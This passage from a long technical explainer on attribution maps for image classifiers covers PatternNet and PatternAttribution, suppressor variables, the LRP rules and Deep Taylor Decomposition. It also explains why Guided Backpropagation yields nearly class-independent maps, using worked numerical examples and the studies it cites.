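PatternNet does much worse here. Its maps are (1, 0.8) for $A$ and (0.8, 1) for $B$, which have a cosine similarity of about 0.98. The true signal for $A$ is (1, 0). The error comes from fitting each neuron's pattern separately, as though the hidden units were unrelated, when they have a correlation of 0.8. Much of what varies with $h_1$ also varies with $h_2$, and PatternNet counts it twice. Haufe's full formula for a model with several outputs, which Gjølbye and colleagues restate, is

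$$A = \Sigma_X\, W\, \Sigma_S^{-1}$$

where $\Sigma_X$ is the covariance matrix of the inputs, $W$ holds one column of weights per output, and $\Sigma_S$ is the covariance matrix of the outputs. The last factor removes the overlap. Using it for the hidden layer gives the correct signal, (1, 0). Kindermans and colleagues leave it out and treat every neuron independently, so their claim of being correct for linear models holds for a single linear neuron but not for PatternNet on a stack of linear layers.

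### The tests on VGG-16

Kindermans and colleagues tested their methods on a VGG-16 that had already been trained on ImageNet. Their first test measures how well an estimator $S$ separates signal from distractor in the input of a single neuron:

$$\rho(S) = 1 - \max_v\, \operatorname{corr}\big(w^T x,\; v^T (x - S(x))\big)$$

The term $x - S(x)$ is what remains after removing the estimated signal, and $v$ is the vector that best predicts the neuron's output from that remainder. If no $v$ can predict the output, the estimator has captured all the signal that a linear prediction can find, and $\rho$ is 1. In the two-pixel example, the pattern leaves only noise, so its $\rho$ is 1. The estimator that follows the weights leaves $\varepsilon + y/2$ in both pixels, so its $\rho$ is about 0.55 if $y$ and $\varepsilon$ have the same variance.

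They split the data three ways:

- The first half of ImageNet's training images, to fit the patterns.
- The second half of the training images, to fit $v$.
- The 50,000 validation images, to compute the scores.

Fitting the patterns took three to four hours on four GPUs. Fitting $v$ took about 24 hours on one GPU for each type of estimator, but users of the method don't need that step. Once the patterns are fitted, making a map takes no more computation than a gradient.

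Random directions, the baseline, removed almost none of the correlation. The weights removed some in the first layer, where the filters apparently resemble the patterns, but did little better than random directions in higher layers. The fitted patterns removed much more in every layer. The linear and two-part patterns did about equally well in all but one of the convolutional layers, and the two-part patterns did best in the dense layers.

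The patterns predictably did best, because Kindermans and colleagues had derived them to remove exactly this correlation, but using separate images rules out that they merely fit noise in the training set. The poor result for the weights is more informative, because it undermines the assumption that Kindermans and colleagues see behind Guided Backpropagation, that a neuron's signal lies along its weights. The measure can't test the z-rule's assumption that the whole input is signal, because the remainder is then zero and there is nothing to correlate.

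The second test evaluates the whole map. Kindermans and colleagues divided each image into patches of 9×9 pixels and ranked them by the sum of their attributions. In each of 100 steps, they replaced one more patch with its average colour, starting with the highest-ranked, and recorded the probability of the class the network had originally chosen. A good ranking should make this probability fall quickly.

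Two-part patterns gave the fastest fall by a large margin. The z-rule came next, slightly ahead of the estimator based on the weights. Surprisingly, linear patterns beat only a random order. They had scored about as well as two-part patterns in nearly all the convolutional layers, so good separation in most single neurons evidently doesn't guarantee a good map.

Neither test measured whether the maps change with the class. The first concerns single neurons and has no target class. The second tracks only the class that the network chose, and the sample pictures show each photograph with a single predicted label. Alber later showed PatternNet and PatternAttribution on VGG-16 beside Guided Backpropagation and LRP, again only for the highest-scoring class.

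PatternNet recovered a signal close to the original photograph without any extra ReLUs, which pleased Kindermans and colleagues. But the photograph is the same for every class, so a map that resembles it may not be specific to the logit it is meant to explain.

### Suppressor variables

The second pixel in the example is what statisticians call a suppressor variable. Such a variable has no statistical relation to the thing being predicted but still improves the prediction, usually by helping to remove noise from another input. Haufe, Wilming and colleagues (2024) give a medical example in *Explainable AI needs formalization*. A disease may depend on blood pressure but not on age. Normal blood pressure rises with age, so a good model uses age to correct for this. They suggest that lighting and weather could play the same role in photographs.

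In the two-pixel example, PatternAttribution gives the second pixel, a suppressor, a value of zero, although changing that pixel from 2 to 0 would raise the output from 0.5 to 2.5. This breaks the sensitivity axiom, which requires a non-zero value here and which Guided Backpropagation also breaks. Haufe and colleagues argue that suppressors should get zero. People use these maps to check a model against expert knowledge, to look for new associations or to decide what to change in the world, and they argue that all of these uses require a highlighted feature to have a real association with the target. For example, a doctor who sees "age" highlighted might conclude that age is a risk factor for the disease.

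I think the dispute is about two different questions: where the information about a class lies, and which pixels the network's output depends on.

 

Both questions are reasonable, but a map can be right for one and wrong for the other. This difference also affects the deletion test, which removes pixels and measures how much the predictions worsen. In *Theoretical Behavior of XAI Methods in the Presence of Suppressor Variables*, Wilming, Kieslich and colleagues (2023) proved for a simple two-feature problem that removing a suppressor makes the predictions worse. The test therefore favors maps that highlight suppressors, so PatternAttribution's success on it can't show that the method handles suppressors well.

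A fairer check needs data in which the informative pixels are known. Wilming, Budding and colleagues (2021) built such data for *Scrutinizing XAI using linear ground-truth data with suppressor variables*. They created 100 datasets of 1,000 images, each image 8×8 pixels, and trained linear classifiers on them. The class signal appeared in the upper left and lower left corners, and a distractor appeared in the upper left and upper right, so any importance given to the right half was an error.

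PatternNet and PatternAttribution scored highest among methods that explain single predictions of a neural network, for both medium and strong signals. The gradient came next. Two versions of LRP did moderately well but marked the upper right corner even when the classifier was nearly perfect. PatternAttribution also had a weakness, in that it gave much less importance to the upper left corner, where signal and distractor overlap, than to the lower left.

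Wilming and colleagues also noticed that the two methods' maps for a single image looked almost the same as their average over all images, and barely resembled the image. They concluded that the statistics of the training data dominate these maps. This was unavoidable in their experiment because a single-layer network has no ReLU masks. PatternAttribution's map for a given class is then always $w \odot a$ times the logit, so only its scale can change from image to image. In a deep network the masks depend on the image, so the result may not carry over.

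The 2023 analysis confirms that PatternAttribution assigns zero relevance to a suppressor in the linear case. According to the same analysis, Deep Taylor Decomposition can produce almost any explanation in more complex models, depending on the choice of root points.

### Patterns for non-linear models

Gjølbye and colleagues report that PatternNet and PatternAttribution have shown weaknesses on XAI-TRIS, a set of artificial images with suppressors where the classes aren't always linearly separable. Their alternative, PatternLocal, doesn't fit a pattern to each neuron. It works on the model as a whole:

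1. Fit a linear model that imitates the classifier near the image in question. One way is LIME, which switches parts of the image off at random and records how the output changes.
2. Apply this linear model to the training images, giving more weight to those that resemble the image in question.
3. Compute the pattern from these weighted images.

With $\tilde{y}$ for the linear model's output and $h(x)$ for a simplified version of each image, such as one value per region, the result is

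$$a = \frac{\operatorname{cov}_{\Pi}[h(x), \tilde{y}]}{\operatorname{var}_{\Pi}[\tilde{y}] + \lambda}$$

The subscript $\Pi$ marks the weighting by similarity, and $\lambda$ keeps the estimate stable when few training images are close. Apart from these two changes, the formula is the same as the one for a linear pattern.

Gjølbye and colleagues illustrate it with a problem that no linear model can solve. The inputs are $x_1 = s_1 + d$, $x_2 = s_2 - d$ and $x_3 = d$, and the class depends on whether $s_1 s_2$ is positive. The third input is a suppressor, and the ideal classifier computes $(x_1 - x_3)(x_2 + x_3)$. At $s_1 = 2$, $s_2 = 1$ and $d = 1$, the gradient is (1, 2, 1), so the suppressor looks as important as $x_1$. In the pattern, the third input's covariances with the other two cancel its own contribution, so the result is proportional to (1, 2, 0). In a simulation with 2,500 samples,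 PatternLocal gave the suppressor almost no importance, while LIME and the gradient gave it substantial importance.

Gjølbye and colleagues used 40,000 XAI-TRIS images of 64×64 pixels, each with block shapes hidden in noise. PatternLocal beat LIME, Guided Backpropagation and several other methods when the class depended on a combination of two shapes, and when the shapes could move and rotate. But two plain edge detectors did as well or better with moving shapes and spatially correlated noise. The edge detectors failed on example brain scans with artificial lesions, which don't have clear edges. The comparison didn't include PatternNet or PatternAttribution, so it doesn't show how much PatternLocal improves on them. They also tuned every method's settings against the known answers on separate validation images, which nobody can do for a real photograph.

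PatternLocal assumes that the same part of the image means roughly the same thing across the training set. Gjølbye and colleagues consider this reasonable for medical scans taken from standard angles, but say it may fail for natural images. The method may therefore not transfer directly to ImageNet, where a zebra can stand anywhere in the picture.

Haufe and colleagues return to edge detectors in the April 2026 version of their paper, citing a controlled study from the same year by Clark, Oliveira and colleagues. In that study, explanation methods mostly highlighted visually striking features, whether or not those features carried information about the class, and even when the features had been absent from the training data.

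## How does LRP make its map, and how do its rules differ?

PatternAttribution shares with LRP the principle that a neuron hands down exactly as much relevance as it receives. Bach, Binder and colleagues (2015) introduced LRP in *On Pixel-Wise Explanations for Non-Linear Classifier Decisions by Layer-Wise Relevance Propagation*. The backward pass starts with the logit of the target class and divides it among the neurons of the layer below. It then divides each neuron's share among that neuron's own inputs, and continues down to the pixels. The total stays the same in every layer:

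$$f_k(x) = \cdots = \sum_j R_j^{(l+1)} = \sum_i R_i^{(l)} = \cdots = \sum_p R_p^{(0)}$$

Here $R_i^{(l)}$ is the relevance of neuron $i$ in layer $l$, and the last sum runs over the pixels. If the logit is 3, the pixels' relevances add up to 3. Positive relevance counts as evidence for the class, and negative relevance as evidence against it.

Many different maps satisfy this condition, so Bach and colleagues define LRP as a set of constraints rather than one algorithm. They also give a misleading rule that meets the constraints. It divides relevance according to the absolute size of each contribution, so every pixel gets the same sign as the score and none can count against the class. Montavon, Bach and colleagues (2015) point out in *Explaining NonLinear Classification Decisions with Deep Taylor Decomposition* that even giving the whole score to the first pixel of every image would preserve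 the total. The map's usefulness therefore depends on how LRP divides each neuron's relevance.

### The z-rule is gradient times input

The z-rule, also called LRP-0, divides relevance in proportion to signed contributions. If $a_i$ is the activation of neuron $i$, $w_{ij}$ its weight into neuron $j$ above, and $b_j$ that neuron's bias, then

$$R_i = \sum_j \frac{a_i w_{ij}}{z_j}\,R_j, \qquad z_j = \sum_{i'} a_{i'} w_{i'j} + b_j$$

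In the small two-class network, the image (1, 1) gives $h_1 = h_2 = 3$ and $A = 2h_1 - h_2 = 3$. The hidden units' relevances are their contributions to $A$, which are 6 and −3. Since $h_1 = 2x_1 + x_2$, LRP assigns two thirds of the 6 to the first pixel and one third to the second, giving (4, 2). Since $h_2 = x_1 + 2x_2$, it splits the −3 into (−1, −2). These add up to (3, 0), the correct map for $A$, and the same steps give (0, 3) for $B$.

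LRP needs no separate rule for ReLUs. An inactive neuron has an activation of zero, so it contributes nothing to the layer above and receives no relevance. At max-pooling, Gu and colleagues send all the relevance to the largest value, just as backpropagation sends the whole gradient there.

LRP loses some relevance to biases. If a neuron's inputs contribute 2 and its bias adds 1, the inputs receive only two thirds of the neuron's relevance. Bach and colleagues suggest spreading the remaining third over the inputs, while Gu and colleagues leave biases out of the backward pass.

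In a network with only linear layers, ReLUs and max-pooling, and no biases, the z-rule gives exactly the gradient multiplied by the input. To see why, let $g_j$ be the derivative of the target logit with respect to $a_j$, and suppose that $R_j = a_j g_j$ in some layer. This holds at the top, where the relevance is the logit itself and its derivative is 1. An active neuron has $a_j = z_j$, so in the layer below

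$$R_i = \sum_{j\ \text{active}} \frac{a_i w_{ij}}{a_j}\,a_j g_j = a_i \sum_{j\ \text{active}} w_{ij}\, g_j = a_i g_i$$

The same relation then holds at each lower layer, down to the pixels. The equality still holds with biases if $z_j$ includes them, but the pixel values then no longer add up to the logit.

Sixt and colleagues therefore class the z-rule as a gradient method. It also has the gradient's limits. For the image (1, −1), where $h_2$ is inactive, it gives (4, −2) for $A$ and (−2, 1) for $B$, which is the same map with the signs reversed and the values halved. The z-rule in a ReLU network is an exception to the claim in *Towards Explainable Artificial Intelligence* (2019) that LRP avoids the erratic jumps of gradients because it doesn't rely on them.

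### The ε-rule

The z-rule becomes unstable when contributions nearly cancel. Suppose a neuron with a relevance of 1 has inputs that contribute 100 and −99.9. The z-rule gives them relevances of 1,000 and −999. The ε-rule limits this by moving the denominator away from zero:

$$R_i = \sum_j \frac{a_i w_{ij}}{z_j + \varepsilon\,\mathrm{sign}(z_j)}\,R_j$$

With ε = 1, the two inputs receive about 91 and −91, but ε absorbs most of this neuron's relevance, so the total falls from 1 to 0.09.

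The choice of ε matters, and it varies widely in practice. The default in Julia-XAI's *LRP Rule Overview* is one millionth, which leaves the z-rule almost unchanged. *Resolving challenges in deep learning-based analyses of histopathological images using explanation methods* uses ε = 1 in the final layer of its tissue classifiers. On the small network, ε = 1 in both layers gives weaker maps, (1.69, 0) for $A$ and (0, 1.69) for $B$, but they still separate the classes perfectly.

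### From the αβ-rule to the z+-rule

Bach and colleagues also proposed dividing positive and negative contributions separately. In the notation that later papers use,

$$R_i = \sum_j \left(\alpha\,\frac{(a_i w_{ij})^+}{\sum_{i'}(a_{i'} w_{i'j})^+} - \beta\,\frac{(a_i w_{ij})^-}{\sum_{i'}(a_{i'} w_{i'j})^-}\right) R_j, \qquad \alpha - \beta = 1$$

The superscripts select the positive and negative contributions. With α = 2 and β = 1, the positive contributors to a neuron share 2 times its relevance and the negative contributors share −1 times its relevance, however closely they cancel. These fixed totals prevent the instability of the z-rule, under which both amounts can grow without limit. The αβ-rule needs contributions of both signs. If a neuron has only positive ones, the second fraction is 0/0, and simply dropping it passes down twice the neuron's relevance.

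According to *Methods for Interpreting and Understanding Deep Neural Networks* (2017), α = 2 and β = 1 worked well on CaffeNet, but α = 1 and β = 0 was more stable on the deeper GoogleNet. The second setting ignores negative contributions altogether. It is the z+-rule, or LRP-α1β0:

$$R_i = \sum_j \frac{(a_i w_{ij})^+}{\sum_{i'}(a_{i'} w_{i'j})^+}\,R_j$$

*Explaining and Interpreting LSTMs* (2019) describes it as a default in computer vision, with no parameter to set and only positive values in the map. On the small network, $h_1$ is the only positive contributor to $A$, so it receives the whole 3 and divides it into (2, 1). The map for $B$ is (1, 2). The second pixel has no effect on $A$, but it still receives a relevance of 1 because the rule drops the −3 that would have cancelled it.

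### The γ-rule

The γ-rule, a later addition, strengthens positive weights without removing the negative ones:

$$R_i = \sum_j \frac{a_i\,(w_{ij} + \gamma w_{ij}^+)}{\sum_{i'} a_{i'}\,(w_{i'j} + \gamma w_{i'j}^+)}\,R_j$$

Without biases, γ = 0 gives the z-rule, and a very large γ gives the z+-rule when the activations are non-negative. The small network shows what happens in between:

| γ | Map for $A$ | Map for $B$ | Cosine similarity |
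|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (z-rule) | (3, 0) | (0, 3) | 0 |
| 0.25 | (2.67, 0.33) | (0.33, 2.67) | 0.25 |
| 1 | (2.33, 0.67) | (0.67, 2.33) | 0.53 |
| ∞ (z+-rule) | (2, 1) | (1, 2) | 0.80 |

Every row preserves the total of 3. The maps for the two classes nevertheless grow more alike as γ rises. Julia-XAI's default is 0.25.

### Rules for pixels, and composite LRP

The z+-rule suits layers whose inputs are never negative, which is true after a ReLU but not for pixels that preprocessing has shifted. Deep Taylor Decomposition has a separate rule for inputs with known limits. If pixel $i$ lies between $l_i$ and $u_i$, the bounded-input rule is

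$$R_i = \sum_j \frac{x_i w_{ij} - l_i w_{ij}^+ - u_i w_{ij}^-}{\sum_{i'}\left(x_{i'} w_{i'j} - l_{i'} w_{i'j}^+ - u_{i'} w_{i'j}^-\right)}\,R_j$$

The bounded-input rule measures a pixel's value from the lowest possible value if its weight is positive and from the highest if its weight is negative, so no share is negative. Suppose pixels range from −1 to 1 and the image is (1, 0). The z-rule gives all of $h_1$'s relevance to the first pixel, because the second is zero. The bounded-input rule gives a fifth of it to the second pixel, so a pixel can appear in the map even if it is neither darker nor lighter than average.

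Composite LRP uses different rules in different layers of one network. A common arrangement for convolutional networks is:

| Part of the network | Usual rule |
|---|---|
| Dense layers near the logits | z-rule or ε-rule |
| Convolutional layers | αβ-rule, often the z+-rule |
| First layer, next to the pixels | bounded-input rule or flat rule |

Alber implements the version with the ε-rule in the dense layers. *Investigating the fidelity of explainable artificial intelligence methods* (2022) describes a version with the z-rule in those layers, and a variant that adds the flat rule, which divides a neuron's relevance equally among its inputs. *How Much Can I Trust You?* (2020) combines the z-, ε- and γ-rules. Papers that use "composite LRP" therefore need to specify which combination of rules they used.

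The arrangement keeps negative relevance in the layers nearest the logits, where the target class enters the calculation. The z+-rule in the lower layers doesn't delete this negative relevance, because it divides negative and positive relevance in the same way. On the small network, the z-rule in the top layer gives (6, −3), and the z+-rule in the lower layer turns this into (3, 0), which is correct. This is a favourable case, because the lower layer has no negative weights for the z+-rule to ignore.

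### Five methods on the small network

For the image (1, 1), the methods covered so far give these maps:

| Method | Map for $A$ | Map for $B$ |
|---|---|---|
| Gradient | (3, 0) | (0, 3) |
| Guided Backpropagation | (4, 2) | (2, 4) |
| PatternAttribution | (3, 0) | (0, 3) |
| LRP, z-rule | (3, 0) | (0, 3) |
| LRP, z+-rule | (2, 1) | (1, 2) |

Guided Backpropagation and the z+-rule agree up to scale. Both remove the −1 between $h_2$ and $A$, Guided Backpropagation because it arrives as a negative backward signal and the z+-rule because it is a negative weight. For this reason, *Unifying Perplexing Behaviors in Modified BP Attributions through Alignment Perspective* groups both methods as gradients with some of the negative terms filtered out.

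The two methods can give different maps. The z+-rule also multiplies by the input, so for the image (2, 1) its map for $A$ is (4.8, 1.2), while Guided Backpropagation still gives (4, 2). The z+-rule would also ignore a negative first-layer weight, which Guided Backpropagation would use.

The z-rule and the z+-rule differ more from each other here than the z-rule does from the plain gradient, so the name "LRP" alone is a poor guide to whether a map is class-specific. Gu and colleagues found the same animals highlighted for "zebra" and "elephant" when they used the z+-rule in every layer except the first. The noisy LRP maps that Kindermans and colleagues criticised came from the z-rule, so neither result carries over to the other rule.

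### Deep Taylor Decomposition

Montavon and colleagues developed Deep Taylor Decomposition because researchers had chosen LRP's rules mainly by trial and error. It derives them from the Taylor expansion, which approximates a function near a point from its value and derivatives there. If the point is a root $\tilde{x}$, where $f(\tilde{x}) = 0$, the first-order terms divide the score among the pixels:

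$$R_p = \left.\frac{\partial f}{\partial x_p}\right|_{\tilde{x}} (x_p - \tilde{x}_p)$$

Montavon and colleagues illustrate this with a detector for buildings. A good root would be the same photograph with the building blurred and the trees and sky unchanged, so the difference $x - \tilde{x}$ contains only the building. Finding such an image for a whole network is slow and may fail. Bach and colleagues had also noted that the nearest root can look identical to the original photograph. Deep Taylor Decomposition therefore expands each neuron separately, which makes roots easy to find.

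One starts at the neuron's input $a$ and moves along some direction $v$ until the weighted sum is zero. Each input then receives the share $w_i v_i / (w^T v)$ of the neuron's relevance. For the logit $A$, with inputs (3, 3) and weights (2, −1), three directions give three familiar or nearly familiar rules:

| Direction $v$ | Root | Relevance of $h_1$ and $h_2$ | Rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| The whole input, (3, 3) | (0, 0) | (6, −3) | z-rule |
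| The weights, (2, −1) | (1.8, 3.6) | (2.4, 0.6) | $w^2$-rule |
| Only inputs with positive weights, (3, 0) | (1.5, 3) | (3, 0) | z+-rule |

PatternAttribution belongs to the same scheme, with the fitted pattern as the direction.

Montavon and colleagues call a map "consistent" if it preserves the total and contains no negative values. The second condition amounts to assuming that no pixel is evidence against the class. The z+-rule meets both conditions, and its root stays among the non-negative values that a ReLU can produce. But the z-rule's pixel map for $A$, (3, 0), is also consistent, although the rule produces a −3 in the hidden layer. The z+-rule removes negative values from every layer, which is a much stronger condition than removing them from the finished map.

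### Objections to the theory

Gu and colleagues asked whether LRP loses the class because Deep Taylor Decomposition drops the higher-order terms of the expansion. They proved that including those terms leads to the same rules, so dropping them can't be the cause. They object instead to the step from one layer to the next. As they describe it, the theory assumes that each neuron's relevance equals its activation, which is true only at the top. In the small network, the hidden activations are (3, 3) but the z+-rule's relevances for $A$ are (3, 0), which supports their objection.

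The theory's version for deep networks partly avoids this objection because it needs a weaker assumption, that relevance is the activation times a positive constant. Sixt and Landgraf (2022) argue in *A Rigorous Study Of The Deep Taylor Decomposition* that no such constant can hold for all inputs. It could hold locally if the root is in the same linear region as the input, meaning the surrounding set of inputs over which the network's gradient doesn't change.

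This requirement is central to their critique. The first-order expansion is exact only within that region, and they prove that expanding layer by layer doesn't enlarge it. They then consider two ways to choose the roots:

- If the root stays fixed while the input varies within the region, the relevance is essentially the gradient times $(x - \tilde{x})$. The theory then offers nothing more stable than the gradient, which it set out to improve on.
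- If the root moves with the input, its derivative enters the relevance of the layer below. The theory hardly restricts how the root may move, so a suitable choice can justify any map at all.

Sixt and Landgraf also computed the roots explicitly for 1,000 inputs to a random network with three layers of ten neurons. All four rules they tried produced some roots outside the input's linear region, even though the test checked only whether the gradients matched. Some roots gave exactly the same network output as the original input, so they can't explain what produced that output. The experiment shows that the rules don't guarantee a root in the right region, but we can't infer from a tiny untrained network how often the roots fail in VGG-16. Sixt and Landgraf expect deeper networks to be worse because they have many more regions.

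Their critique removes a reason to trust the z+-rule, but the rule could still give good maps without a proof. Leila Arras, Ahmed Osman and Wojciech Samek had defended it by testing its maps on CLEVR-XAI, their benchmark of questions about computer-generated scenes. They found that the maps highlighted the right objects, and suggested that the loss of class information might matter only in networks with very many layers.

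Sixt and Landgraf repeated the setup with a network that answered 93.47% of the questions correctly. For 1,000 cases, they compared the map for the correct answer with the map for a wrong answer of the same kind, such as "sphere" instead of "cube", and with a map for a different question. The highlighted region moved when they changed the question, but switching to the wrong answer made no visible difference to the map.

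Both findings can be true because the network combines an encoding of the question with the image features before its later layers, so the question affects which parts of the image produce strong activations. The map can then highlight the right object without using the answer it is meant to explain. This is a serious problem for the defence, since a benchmark that measures only the highlight's location would give such a map a perfect score.

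### LRP for transformers

Much of what researchers now call LRP is for transformers. These networks are built around attention layers and need rules that the original method didn't have. Attention multiplies computed quantities together. For a product $uv$, gradient times input assigns $uv$ to each factor, so the total relevance is twice the output instead of equal to it. Transformers also contain normalisation layers and, usually, smooth activation functions instead of ReLUs.

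For activation functions, *A Close Look at Decomposition-based XAI-Methods for Transformer Language Models* (2025) gives the identity rule, which passes relevance through unchanged. In a gradient computation, this means replacing the function's derivative with its output divided by its input. This ratio is the same gate $\phi(y)$ that could replace the forward mask in Guided Backpropagation.

The first versions of LRP for transformers covered only parts of the model. *Analyzing Multi-Head Self-Attention* (2019) used LRP to measure the relevance of attention heads and stopped the backward pass before the input. Ali and colleagues extended the method in 2022, but *A Close Look at Decomposition-based XAI-Methods for Transformer Language Models* notes that early implementations left out the dense blocks between attention layers. In 2024, Achtibat and colleagues published AttnLRP, which includes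 rules for attention.

*Transformer Is Inherently a Causal Learner* (2026) applies a closely related method to forecasting models, in the form

$$R(x) = x \odot \tilde{\nabla}_x f(x)$$

where $\tilde{\nabla}$ is a gradient with altered rules at the activation, attention and normalisation layers. The paper describes this as equivalent to the ε-rule up to a rescaling of each layer. It therefore keeps negative contributions, and the z+-rule's particular way of losing the class doesn't automatically carry over. That alone doesn't make the maps class-specific.

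*Always Keep Your Promises* (2025) runs LRP on the graph of operations that automatic-differentiation software records, instead of on a list of known layer types. An operation normally passes its relevance on only after it has received relevance from everything it feeds into. *Revisiting LRP* (2025) argues that versions of LRP for transformers also need to attribute relevance to position.

For images, *EVO-LRP* (2025) tunes LRP by evolutionary search, combines maps optimised for different quality scores, and subtracts a map for all classes together. It shows the result beside maps from Grad-CAM, LIME and the z-rule and describes it as sharper and less noisy, but sharpness is not evidence that the map is specific to the class.

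## Why does Guided Backpropagation show nearly the same picture for every class?

Most of a Guided Backpropagation map depends on which neurons the image activated, and this part is common to all classes. The backward ReLU removes the negative signals that could have cancelled it, so it appears whichever class the backward pass starts from. Experiments from 2016 pointed to this common part, and a theory from 2018 explained where it comes from.

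### Maps of whatever is in the foreground

In *Salient deconvolutional networks* (2016), Mahendran and Vedaldi compared the gradient, DeconvNet and a combination of the two called DeSaliNet, which uses the same ReLU rule as Guided Backpropagation. They wanted to know whether the pictures describe the neuron that the backward pass starts from.

In "Salient Deconvolutional Networks", Mahendran and Vedaldi ran a photograph of a house through AlexNet and stored the ReLU masks and max-pooling switches. Keeping both fixed, they started the backward pass in turn from the most active neuron in a layer, from another neuron picked at random, and from a random positive mixture of all the neurons in that layer. The resulting pictures barely differed, particularly when the pass started from a deeper layer.

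So the masks and switches determine most of the picture. They contain a lot of information about the image. Mahendran and Vedaldi trained networks to rebuild an image from a classifier's output using the masks, the switches or both. The error with both was 15% lower than with the switches alone and 46% lower than with the masks alone. Mahendran and Vedaldi compare this information to the phase of a Fourier transform, which records where an image's wave components lie but not how strong they are. An image with the right phases but random strengths still shows the original outlines.

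They also tried eight versions of the backward pass on one image. Edges appeared only in the versions with a backward ReLU, and the best of these still showed edges when the pooling switches were removed. A backward ReLU makes the backward signal non-negative, like the activations the image produced, so the signal resembles those activations whichever class it started from.

Mahendran and Vedaldi concluded that the gradient and DeSaliNet pick out any foreground object that the network recognises, and that the choice of class neuron doesn't control which one. They tested the first part on 4,276 images with known object outlines. The images covered 445 categories, only 215 of which were among the 1,000 classes that the networks had learned. They passed each map to GrabCut, a program that cuts an object out of its background from a rough guess, and measured the overlap with the true outline:

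| Starting guess for GrabCut | Overlap, AlexNet | Overlap, VGG-16 |
|---|---|---|
| Gradient | 57.1% | 56.3% |
| DeSaliNet | 55.6% | 56.3% |
| DeconvNet | 48.3% | 48.2% |
| Fixed blob, same for every image | 46.3% | 46.3% |

Much of the score comes from GrabCut, since even the blob reaches 46.3%. But the gradient and DeSaliNet score about ten points higher than the blob, on images whose categories the networks had mostly not trained on. The maps are therefore useful for finding objects in general, which is different from finding the evidence for one class.

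### A network with random weights

Nie and colleagues explained the effect with an untrained network. It has one convolutional layer with a ReLU, followed by a dense layer that outputs the logits. (They call it a three-layer network because they count the input.) Every weight is drawn at random from a normal distribution with mean zero, so any recognisable picture produced by the backward pass can't reflect anything learned about classes.

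Let $x_j$ be the $j$-th patch of the image, $w_i$ the $i$-th of $N$ filters, and $V_{ij,k}$ the weight that connects filter $i$ at patch $j$ to logit $k$. The logit is

$$f_k(x) = \sum_{i=1}^{N}\sum_j V_{ij,k}\,\max(0,\ w_i^T x_j)$$

Guided Backpropagation sends the following signal back to patch $j$, with $\sigma(t) = \max(0, t)$ as before:

$$g_j = \sum_{i=1}^{N} \sigma(V_{ij,k})\;\mathbb{1}[w_i^T x_j > 0]\;w_i$$

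The signal is a weighted sum of filters. The backward ReLU prevents negative coefficients, and the forward mask keeps only filters that fire on the patch. A filter that fires lies within 90° of the patch, so it has a positive component along the patch. Its remaining component is equally likely to point in either direction. In the sum of many such filters, the components along the patch accumulate and the others cancel, so the sum points along the patch.

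Suppose a patch is (1, 0) and the four filters are (1, 1), (1, −1), (−1, 1) and (−1, −1). Only the first two fire, and their sum, (2, 0), points along the patch. If one class gives them coefficients of 2 and 1, the signal is (3, 1), and if another gives them 1 and 2, it is (3, −1). The first component, which lies along the patch, is the same for both classes, and only the second depends on the class. With $N$ random filters, the common part grows in proportion to $N$ and the varying part only in proportion to $\sqrt{N}$, so the varying part becomes a smaller share of the signal as $N$ grows.

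The plain gradient has no such common part, because its coefficients can be negative. With coefficients of 1 and −1, the gradient in this example is (0, 2), which has no component along the patch. Guided Backpropagation drops the −1 and gives (1, 1). Over many random filters, the gradient's positive and negative coefficients cancel on average and leave only noise. DeconvNet has no forward mask, so it adds up filters that point in every direction, which also gives noise.

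For normally distributed weights with standard deviation $c$, the averages are exact:

$$\mathbb{E}\big[\sigma(V_{ij,k})\big] = \frac{c}{\sqrt{2\pi}}, \qquad \mathbb{E}\big[\mathbb{1}[w_i^T x_j>0]\,w_i\big] = \frac{c}{\sqrt{2\pi}}\,\frac{x_j}{\lVert x_j\rVert}$$

The weights and filters are independent, so the average signal per filter is the product of the two, a constant times $x_j / \lVert x_j\rVert$. A different class has different values of $V_{ij,k}$ but the same average, so $k$ disappears. Putting the patches back together gives the theorem: in this random network, if the number of filters is large enough, Guided Backpropagation's map for any logit is approximately the image,

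$$s_k(x) \approx x$$

### What the theorem assumes

The averages are exact, but reconstructing the whole image from them requires further assumptions. The formula divides each patch by its length, so a faint patch comes out as strong as a vivid one. Nie and colleagues recover the image by assuming that all patches have the same length, which isn't true of a photograph with a bright animal against a dim wall. They also ignore the borders, where fewer patches overlap. Without these assumptions, the map would show the same structures with their local contrast evened out, and it still wouldn't depend on the class.

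For filters with $p$ weights and an error of at most $\varepsilon$, the theory requires roughly $p/\varepsilon^2$ filters, ignoring some smaller factors. A 3×3 filter over three colour channels has 27 weights, so an error of 0.1 requires a few thousand filters at most. A neuron connected to every value of a 224×224 colour image has 150,528 weights, so the same error requires about 15 million neurons. The clean look of the maps therefore depends heavily on the small filters of convolutional networks.

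Nie and colleagues checked this prediction with a photograph of a tabby cat. A random convolutional layer with 256 filters of size 7×7 produced a recognisable cat, while a random dense layer with 4,096 neurons produced noise. Even when they shrank the dense network's input to 64×64 and used 70,000 neurons, its picture was worse than that from a convolutional layer with 64 filters. The overlap between patches probably helps too. The filters moved two pixels at a time, so each pixel belonged to about twelve patches, and adding up these patches averages out more of the noise.

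Max-pooling makes DeconvNet behave much like Guided Backpropagation. The largest value in a pooling window usually comes from a filter that fired, so the pooling switches roughly replace the missing forward mask. The match is imperfect because a window can contain positive values from several filters, of which pooling keeps only the largest, or no positive values at all. Nie and colleagues suggest that this mismatch causes the odd textures in DeconvNet's pictures. When they added max-pooling to the random network, DeconvNet produced a recognisable cat instead of noise.

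### Deeper random networks

Nie and colleagues extend the result to deeper networks by arguing that the signal arriving at the first hidden layer behaves like a new set of random weights with mean zero, so the earlier calculation still applies. This extension is less secure because they ignore the effect of a single weight on whether the neuron above it fires.

That effect is tiny for one neuron, but the theorem adds up many such effects, so ignoring them here is questionable. If we keep them, the argument about patches also applies at each layer, with the activations of the layer below in place of the patch. The backward signal then tends to point along those activations, which depend on the image, not the chosen class. This correction strengthens the conclusion. In a VGG-16 with random weights, Guided Backpropagation reproduced fine detail from the photograph.

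The same argument applies to other methods that discard negative terms. RectGrad, a relative of Guided Backpropagation, sets the lowest part of the backward signal to zero, and Sixt and colleagues ran it with the recommended setting of 98%. The z+-rule of LRP discards negative contributions. If a patch contains only positive values and many random filters distribute relevance over it, each pixel's average share is roughly proportional to its own value, so one layer of the z+-rule also roughly reproduces the image. The argument doesn't apply to the z-rule, which keeps the negative terms.

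Sixt and colleagues nevertheless distinguish Guided Backpropagation's failure from the rank-1 convergence they prove for the z+-rule. Clipping the signal makes the backward pass non-linear, so a theorem about products of fixed matrices doesn't apply to it.

### What training changes

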